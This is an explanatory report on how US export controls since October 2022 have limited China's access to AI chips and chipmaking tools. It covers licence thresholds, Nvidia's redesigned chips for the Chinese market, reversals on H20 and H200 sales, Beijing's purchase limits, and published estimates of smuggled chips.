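# How US chip export controls since October 2022 have affected China's military AI and chip industry

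## What the October 2022 rules restrict, and why

On 7 October 2022 the United States imposed export controls on sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines, parts and expertise for making them. Sellers must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces such rules, and for most of these goods its default is to refuse. The main stated purpose was to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Washington tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, and both tightened and loosened them in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

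### AI chips and how factories make them

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition that can run in parallel, so an AI chip consists largely of thousands of small arithmetic units working at once.

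By a common rule of thumb, training an AI model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, became the standard chip for AI work in 2023. Ten thousand H100s would finish the training in about 17 days if they sustained 40 per cent of their peak speed, and one thousand would need almost six months. The chips must also exchange results constantly because they share one job, and slow links between them leave much of their computing capacity idle.

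Unlike training, running a finished model leaves its weights unchanged. The chip produces its answer one token at a time and fetches the weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed often limits the work more than arithmetic does. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. "Compute" usually means the computing power available for training and running models.

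A chip factory, or "fab", coats a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, projects a circuit pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etches the pattern to form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The process can take two months and thousands of steps, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The fab then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. An AI chip may contain several dies plus its memory stacks. Yield, the share of dies or finished packages that work, strongly affects cost and output. A wafer with room for 60 large dies gives 48 usable ones at 80 per cent yield and 12 at 20 per cent.

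Lithography is the process of printing a chip's circuit pattern. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which prints much finer lines in a single pass. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The industry also names each generation of chipmaking, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the advanced node at 65 nm in 2005 and 3 nm in 2022.

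Analysts add up different types of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of one H100. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5 H100e. The measure ignores memory, networking and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas.

### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires a licence to send China any chip that exceeds a set arithmetic speed and can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It also requires one for any computer containing such a chip. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explains the second condition in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chips that work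 in large groups in data centres need fast links, so the condition spares powerful chips for single machines such as game consoles. Allen says the licence requirement is in practice a ban.

Under a separate restriction, an exporter who knows that a chip or component will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, even if the chip is too slow to need one otherwise. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

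For chipmaking the rule combines a list of controlled tools with a restriction on certain factories. A supplier may not knowingly send an American item of any kind, however simple, for chip production at a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, unless BIS grants a licence. The agency's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the thresholds:

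- logic chips, which do the processing, at 16 or 14 nm and below, with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those nodes;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS presumes it will deny licences for Chinese-owned fabs, but decides case by case for plants in China owned by multinationals. It also requires licences for parts that would help Chinese firms build their own chipmaking machines. The rules still allowed production of older chips. At a 2022 event held by the think tank CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, Estevez, then head of BIS, said China could go on making chips at 28 nm and above, "for washing machines and the like".

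The rule also covers the people needed to install, tune and repair the machines. "US persons" need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they handle no American goods. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the term includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone present in the United States, and American companies and their foreign branches. Estevez told the CNAS audience that he was targeting people who make decisions or work on the production lines, and was "not trying to go after the billing clerk". Within months, numerous American executives and engineers in China's chip industry had resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*.

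The rules extend furthest in covering goods that never enter the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS created two new rules of this kind, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. Estevez explained that this meant a Chinese company could no longer design a high-end AI chip, have TSMC of Taiwan make it, and import it into China. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker and, like every advanced fab, depends on American equipment.

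BIS also expanded an existing foreign direct product rule to cover 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, its list of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. They include the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, several national supercomputing centres, and commercial AI firms such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS argued that ordinary export controls could not adequately restrict these buyers, because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States.

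*Summary of Tech Controls*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that American toolmakers would lose $1.4 billion a year in sales if the restrictions fell only on Chinese-owned fabs, and $5.2 billion if they also fell on foreign-owned ones. This assumes that lost sales are proportional to each group's share of China's chipmaking capacity at 22 nm and below. A second method, based on expected equipment spending, gave $2.8 billion and $4.7 billion for 2023. Neither method accounts for the possibility that toolmakers with long order backlogs would sell to other customers instead.

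### The stated reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rules on military, nuclear and human-rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS said China was also using it to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms, with simulation replacing some physical tests, and was using AI to monitor and track citizens.

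The specific evidence in the rule is narrower than these claims. It mostly concerns supercomputers, and BIS took it from earlier Entity List decisions. For example, in 2015 the US government concluded that the National University of Defense Technology had used American processors to build its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, and believed both were used for nuclear weapons work. BIS named military uses of AI but did not describe any system or unit.

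Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had set out a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that for advanced logic and memory chips it now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Staying two generations ahead would let the export limit rise as technology improves. Asked at the CNAS event whether the chip threshold would rise in this way, Estevez said he expected it to stay where it was. A fixed threshold widens the gap each year between what China may buy and what everyone else can buy. Allen, speaking to The Wire China, accepted that the controls were intended to limit China's future capacity and would not cripple its AI industry at once.

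Whether the rules are still a military measure depends on how one interprets their aim. Estevez insisted that they were purely about national security, not about damaging China's economy. In his CSIS analysis, Allen defended the logic of the policy, which he described as "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry". These two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because officials had come to believe that they could not constrain the Chinese military without also harming the civilian industry around it. The Chinese government called the policy "technological bullying" and opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in December 2022.

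### From military buyers to the whole country

That belief rests on military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military technology. Export controls had traditionally depended on who the buyer was and how the goods would be used. Until 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS waived licences for sales of some dual-use goods to Chinese military firms for non-military purposes. These controls work only if the seller can tell military from non-military use. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion made this harder and so weakened the existing controls.

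Chinese military buyers had evaded earlier, narrower controls. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Direct sales ended, but according to CSIS's analysis, the National University of Defense Technology bought the banned chips through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. Some suppliers also broke the rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to the same university between 2015 and 2021. The Chinese military also openly requested American chips in its procurement records, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*.

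Starting in 2018, the Trump administration targeted individual companies and machines. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had reportedly ordered an EUV machine that April. Washington pressed the Dutch government to block the sale, and China has never been allowed to buy one. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate committee, Allen (2025) thinks Chinese chipmakers might otherwise be at or near parity with the world's best. That claim can't be tested, but few people doubt that the machines are important.

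Washington next targeted Huawei, a telecommunications company that also designs chips, adding it to the Entity List in 2019 and citing its evasion of sanctions on Iran. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. The law firm Paul Hastings concluded that the change was meant to stop foreign chipmakers from producing for Huawei. Allen notes that in mid-2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, an AI chip that TSMC made at 7 nm, and that Nvidia did not sell an AI chip at that node until 2020. The 2020 measures cut the Ascend line off from TSMC, at least for a time.

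The Department of Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, citing military-civil fusion and SMIC's dealings with China's military industry. It said it would presume denial of licenses for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) called this a "forward-looking" red line, because SMIC was still producing mainly at older nodes. The word "uniquely" left a large loophole, since many chipmaking tools can be used for both old and new nodes.

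The October 2022 rule stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers of the most advanced chips. CSIS's analysis summarizes the reasoning as a message to Beijing that if China fuses its military and civilian sectors, the only realistic way to deny chips to the military is to deny them to everyone. The harm falls largely on companies that do no weapons work. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked whether the harm to China's economy might exceed the harm to its military, and whether BIS had weighed the two. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but that national security would override it.

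### What the policy assumes

The reasoning is that fewer imported chips and fewer chipmaking tools would leave China with less compute. Its developers would then train weaker models and run them on a smaller scale, and a military that draws on those developers would have weaker AI.

Restricting chips alone would have undercut the plan. In early September 2022, news emerged that the US government had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. Critics objected that Nvidia's Chinese customers would turn to Chinese chip designers, giving them the revenue and scale they had lacked. In CSIS's analysis, Allen accepted this objection but thought the restrictions on chipmaking tools answered it, because new customers are of little use to a designer if no factory can make its chips. Other countries could still supply tools, but Estevez said that the roughly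 eleven American tools BIS had newly listed had no foreign competitors yet, and that he expected allies to join the controls before any appeared. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in March 2023. Together with the United States, they account for nearly 90 per cent of world sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

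Any step between restricting chips and weakening China's military could fail. Smugglers can bring chips in, Chinese companies can rent them in data centres abroad, and Chinese fabs can get more out of older machines than US officials expected. Estevez said he "wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity" and that he had restricted components to slow it down. The rule offers the least support for the step from computing power to military strength. BIS listed military uses of advanced computing but did not estimate how much computing any of them requires. A shortage that holds back a commercial AI laboratory may not hold back an army that needs less computing power and can claim the country's chips first.

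## Which AI chips can legally be sold to China

As of December 2026, American companies may sell China their weaker AI chips without a licence. They may sell Nvidia's H200, which dates from 2024, only with a licence, and they may not sell Nvidia's newer flagship data-centre chips at all. The US has changed its limits repeatedly since October 2022, and Nvidia has responded by designing chips that fall just below them. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also restricted which chips its companies may buy, so a chip that is legal to export can still go unsold.

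### The 2022 definition and the A800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. It counted as fast if its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 is also 4,992, so quoting its 8-bit speed instead does not lower the score.

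The A100's links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rule's limit. Nvidia kept the chip's computing speed the same, cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, cutting the link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the A800 and H800 as barely downgraded and blames the design of the rule. That description seems fair for the A800, which lost a third of its link speed. The H800 lost more than half, a handicap in large training runs, although programmers can offset part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. The rule's link-speed condition was meant to exempt chips for stand-alone machines, but it also gave Nvidia an easy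 way to comply by slowing the links.

### The 2023 definition and the H20

In October 2023 BIS closed that route. It dropped link speed and adopted performance density instead, a change that CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* says was aimed largely at chips like the A800 and H800. The rule now rests on two numbers:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the old product of speed and bit length under a formal name.
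- Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's dies that have modern three-dimensional transistors.

For data-centre chips, the thresholds work as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | seller must notify BIS, which can demand a licence |
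| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | seller must notify BIS, which can demand a licence |

The density test stops a company from selling a restricted chip in pieces. If Nvidia cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, and a buyer could install two of them. But the A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. Each half would have half the performance on half the area, so its density would be the same and it would still need a licence.

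CSIS calls the notification band a "gray zone" for chips that fall below the main threshold but might still defeat the rule's purpose. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from these rules if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS also extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery, and added licence requirements for 43 more countries, some of which it saw as likely transit points to China.

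Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the notification band. Nvidia built it on the H100's large die, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled, which puts its density at 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The rules no longer limited link speed and had never limited memory speed, so Nvidia kept both high, as its published specifications show.

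| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

### Why the H20 is weak for training and strong for running models

Training speed depends mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, and the H20 does it at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed. The training run in the earlier example, which takes about 17 days on 10,000 H100s, would take about 117 days on 10,000 H20s. Finishing it in 17 days would need about 67,000 H20s, plus the networking, power and space for them.

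Running a finished model depends more on memory speed. To produce one token for one user, a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, requires the chip to read all 70 gigabytes. The H20 does this faster than the H100, at about 57 times a second compared with about 48. The H20's weak arithmetic hardly matters here, because each token needs roughly 140 billion operations and the chip could perform that many 2,000 times a second if its memory were fast enough.

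The H20's advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users at once, because the chip can then produce a token for each user every time it reads the model's weights. On the same simple assumptions, the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Long conversations restore some of the H20's advantage, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's conversation for every token. ChinaTalk's judgement that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving models therefore holds only for some workloads.

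### How many chips China bought legally

ChinaTalk estimates legal sales up to early 2026, mostly from data compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Rounded, its figures are:

| Chip | Legal sales ended | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
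| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | still pending in part | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is about 460,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk is more confident in this figure than in its estimates of smuggled or rented chips, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The figures for the A800, H800 and H20 are the most reliable, since Nvidia made those models only for China. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and the Chinese share is partly a guess.

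The table's figure for AMD's MI308X, 0.66 H100e per chip, looks wrong. AMD built the chip as its counterpart to the H20, to stay within the rules, but 0.66 H100e implies a total processing performance (TPP) of about 10,500. That is more than twice the 4,800 at which BIS requires a licence regardless of performance density. A chip below 4,800 cannot exceed about 0.3 H100e, so 32,500 of them should add less than 10,000 H100e, a correction that barely changes the total.

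A bigger problem is that H100e ignores memory. H20s make up almost half of the total, and each one counts for so little only because of this omission. Measured by memory speed, 1.5 million H20s match almost 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e figure. The 2023 rule sharply limited the computing power China could buy for training, but for eighteen months it did little to limit China's purchases of chips for running models.

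### Washington's reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS imposed the requirement by letter and did not change its published thresholds, which would still have allowed the H20. The letter covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that these chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sales stopped, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

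The administration reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. He also raised the possibility of selling China a weakened chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, saying he might "take 30% to 50% off of it".

Nvidia was considering such a chip, the B30A, which would reportedly have half the processor dies and half the memory of its flagship B300. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by IFP, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, put the B30A at more than 12 times the processing power of the H20 and more than 18 times the US thresholds. The figure of 18 is based on the lowest threshold, a TPP of 1,600. The B30A would exceed the 4,800 threshold by a factor of about six.

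IFP's stronger argument was that AI laboratories buy computing power by the data centre, so halving each chip's performance does little if they can buy twice as many chips at half the price. It estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. Supporters of sales argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

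The administration did not approve the B30A. In October 2025, according to IFP, a White House adviser said the administration planned to allow only less advanced chips such as the H20, in quantities that preserved the American lead. But in December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and faster memory.

BIS put this into effect in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, but the B30A, with a TPP of about 30,000, is not. Sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer may not put them to military use.

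That last condition brings back the distinction between civilian and military buyers that the October 2022 rule had dropped. BIS is again relying on checking the buyer, even though the H200 is more than three times as powerful as the A100, which BIS restricted in 2022.

The US government also takes a larger share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the US, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

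### Beijing's limits

By the time the US government was willing to allow H20 sales again, the Chinese government had become reluctant to let companies buy the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over the H20's alleged security risks. IFP reported that by October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia product for the Chinese market.

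IFP thought Beijing might have imposed the restrictions to force companies to adopt Chinese chips, or might be holding out for the B30A in trade talks. It expected the restrictions to be brief or to narrow, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. They did narrow, but they have lasted more than a year and now cover a far better chip. Since late 2025, Chinese laboratories' shortage of Nvidia chips has been partly due to their own government's restrictions, which makes the effects of the American controls harder to isolate.

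The US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies import a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for running models (cited in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Allowing imports for training makes some technical sense, since that is where Chinese buyers had been most restricted.

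### How many H200s have arrived

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Five weeks later ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By early November several large internet companies had received about that many, and intermediaries had brought in small additional quantities.

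There is no official count of legal deliveries to the mainland, but these reports suggest they amounted to tens of thousands of chips. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so 50,000 H200s would add the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, less than half of what China gained from the H800.

Two unnamed people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, AsiaOne reported. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes. Chips legally in Hong Kong have therefore already cleared the American controls. If the mainland admitted all 600,000, China's legal purchases since 2020 would more than double, measured in H100e.

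The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 costs around $30,000, that pays for about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. If Kessler was right in July, the stockpile cannot have built up much earlier either. Nvidia may not yet have recorded some shipments as sales, or may have sold chips to intermediaries and booked the revenue elsewhere. The sources may also have overstated the number.

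The $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported in the same quarter. When the first H200s shipped in August, the company still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). On 17 November Kress said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

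Chinese buyers still want H200s. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

### What Nvidia can still sell without a licence

Chinese companies have turned to Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for professional workstations. It is among the most powerful Nvidia chips they can still buy, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Its sale presumably relies on the exemption for products not meant for data centres. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers exceed six million. The buyers plan to use them mainly to run trained AI models, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти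 замовили чипів Nvidia на понад $35 млрд* (2026).

They will get far fewer. Nvidia expects to make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, because it wants most of its capacity at TSMC for its new Rubin data-centre chips. One source said partners might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for, or 300,000 to 600,000 cards for China. Buyers who expect rationing have reason to order more than they need, so the six million probably overstates real demand. Commercial deliveries are due to begin in the first quarter of 2027.

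## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also use many Nvidia chips that American firms cannot legally sell them. Smugglers bring some of these chips into China. Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Analysts' central estimates for each channel roughly match or exceed the 460,000 H100e that China had bought legally by early 2026. Nobody has counted the chips in either channel, so the true figures could easily be half or double the estimates.

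### The alleged smuggling cases

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers chips physically moved into China up to the end of 2025. It starts from twelve cases alleged in American indictments and press investigations, together involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that computing power: 141,000 H100e in a case against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and 111,000 H100e linked to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The other ten range from six chips to about 10,000.

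A plea deal in one of the smaller cases supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China. The two large cases are less settled.

The US Justice Department accuses several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through another company. It has indicted the employees and arrested an executive. Prosecutors give an explicit figure only for the $510 million worth of servers that they say reached China in April and May 2025, but they add that "most of the servers" the intermediary ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. No court had tested the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in late April 2026.

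The Megaspeed figure comes from a discrepancy in the records. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or may be in data centres that Nvidia did not see. Epoch AI treats any number from zero to 50,000 as possible for the chips that went to China.

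The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open in mid-November 2026. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia that may have been shipped onward, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

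The case became political in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). On 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. It will presume denial of any licence to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not assert that any chips had been diverted.

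### From known cases to an estimate

To estimate total smuggling, Epoch AI has to guess what share has been detected. Its median guess is 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a note to the report gives the upper end as 60 per cent. It used as reference points tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25 per cent of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 per cent. It reasons that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender once also exposes earlier deliveries.

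A rough calculation with middle values shows how much depends on this guess. Three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate, which leaves about 150,000. The detection rate then determines the answer:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
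|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |
| 25 per cent | 600,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI's own simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection alone therefore explains nearly the whole range. If the median guess is right, undetected smugglers moved three times as much as detected ones. Two operations account for most of the known total, so that would probably require several more of similar size or a great many small ones.

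Evidence from inside China gives some support to the idea of a large hidden trade. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. The Financial Times later reported that over $1 billion worth of chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the US government was blocking sales of the H20.

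Epoch AI built a second estimate from this market, in three steps.

1. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025.
2. It multiplied these by the chips each vendor sells in a year, usually between 204 and 12,000. For the months of the H20 ban it allowed for larger sellers, because one firm had reportedly sold almost $400 million worth.
3. It assumed that vendors handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and scaled the total up to include those that users import for themselves.

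For example, if 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips a year, the total would be 120,000, or about 146,000 after the last step. The full calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The weakest input is the volume per vendor, where the highest estimate is almost 60 times the lowest. A handful of interviews with sellers, who have reason to exaggerate, can't narrow that range much.

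The published estimate averages the two methods' simulated values, with more weight on the diversion cases. Its median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is higher than 615,000, the simple average of 530,000 and 700,000, because both distributions have long upper tails. An occasional very high value pulls the average up, and no value can be low enough to offset it.

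Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range. Its lower end, 290,000, is above the lower end of either estimate, although Epoch AI added no new evidence at that step. The narrowing would be justified if the two methods had independent errors, but they use some of the same cases, and Epoch AI thinks some chips probably appear in both estimates. A range of about 200,000 to 2 million H100e is safer, with several hundred thousand the most likely amount.

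### How other estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that estimate and added one for 2025. The table gives median estimates in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
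| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for the total is 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its total is probably a little high on its own assumptions, because it counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, each worth about 0.3 H100e.

The estimates differ more in the type of chip than in the number. Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips is about a quarter higher than the 378,000 it derives from CNAS and ChinaTalk, but its estimate of total computing power is almost 50% higher. It assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The Supermicro indictment, the chips missing from Megaspeed and the Financial Times investigation all support a large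 Blackwell share.

The broad agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about vendors would therefore affect all three. A single case can also change the results. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public.

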